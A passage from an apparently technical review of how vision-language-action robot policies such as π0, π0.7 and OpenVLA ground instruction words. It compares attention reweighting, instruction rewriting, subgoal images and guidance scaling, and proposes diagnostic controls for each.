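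The normal instructions are a useful control because they show that the change didn't damage the arm's performance in general. π0 improved most, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used a different, contrastive procedure for that model, so its result is only weak evidence about redistributing attention. Because no object matched the contradictory instructions, the test can't show whether the arm would have gone to a correctly named one. On a physical robot, π0 hovered or closed its gripper on nothing, which could mean either that it understood the instruction better or that an unfamiliar instruction confused it.

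To make this repair diagnostic, the experimenter could raise attention to "red" alone in a scene with a red cube, and raise attention to "the" as a control. As with guidance, more attention to a correctly bound word should help against a scene default, while more attention to a misbound word should make the cylinder more likely.

Rewording the instruction avoids the misbound word. In *VLA Grounder*, Shodiev, Kachaev and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to look at the scene and rewrite the instruction, using only the robot's success as a reward and leaving the VLA unchanged. For instance, "Put champagne glass on plate" works better when "champagne glass" is replaced with "the tall white glass". On seven kinds of picture-choice task, average success rose from 18.3% to 40.0% for π0 and from 24.4% to 63.9% for OpenVLA.

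Since the VLA's weights stayed the same, it must already have had the skills it used with the new wording. This points to a fault in how it handled the original words. But the rewriting model can solve the problem itself and pass on an easier instruction, such as one that gives the target's position. A test of "red" should therefore let the rewriting model change only that word. In the colour tasks, rewording raised OpenVLA's success from 55.7% to 82.8% but left π0's at about 45%, which shows that the source of a fault can differ between models.

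### Newer policies and instructions that go against habit

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested Physical Intelligence's successor to π0.5 and π0.6 on instructions that reverse what its training data show. In the data, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a separate tub. They asked the robot to do the opposite. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the data only showed food moving from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did significantly better than both earlier models on these tests, though the text gives no success rates.

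The improvement doesn't identify a cause, because π0.7 has more varied data and more detailed prompts than its predecessors, among other changes. The microwave test is more informative, because success there depended on "subgoal images", pictures of the desired next state that a separate image-generating model produces from the instruction and the current view. π0.7 could evidently carry out the reversed task once it had a picture of the goal, so much of the difficulty lay in working out that goal from the words.

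A picture could serve the same purpose for the misbound arm, if its model accepts images. The experimenter would keep the word "red" in the instruction and add an image of the gripper holding the red cube. If the arm then takes the cube, it can see and fetch it. The experimenter also needs a control, an image of the gripper holding the green ball. If the arm takes the ball, the picture is overriding the word. That would locate the problem in the instruction or the scene default but wouldn't show which, because a strong enough picture could override either.

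*CogACT2* (2026) reports smaller gains from guidance in a newer policy. Amplifying the instruction's effect with ω = 1.5 raised success from 61.8% to 63.2% on LIBERO-PRO and from 60.2% to 61.2% on a RoboTwin test with varied instructions. The largest gain, from 70.7% to 74.0%, came from a model trained only in tidy RoboTwin scenes and tested in randomized ones. Success in that test rose only to 70.9% when the reference prediction lacked the image as well as the instruction, so isolating the instruction's effect mattered. But guidance evidently also helps when the scene has changed, so an arm's improvement with guidance does not prove that a familiar habit was overriding its instructions.
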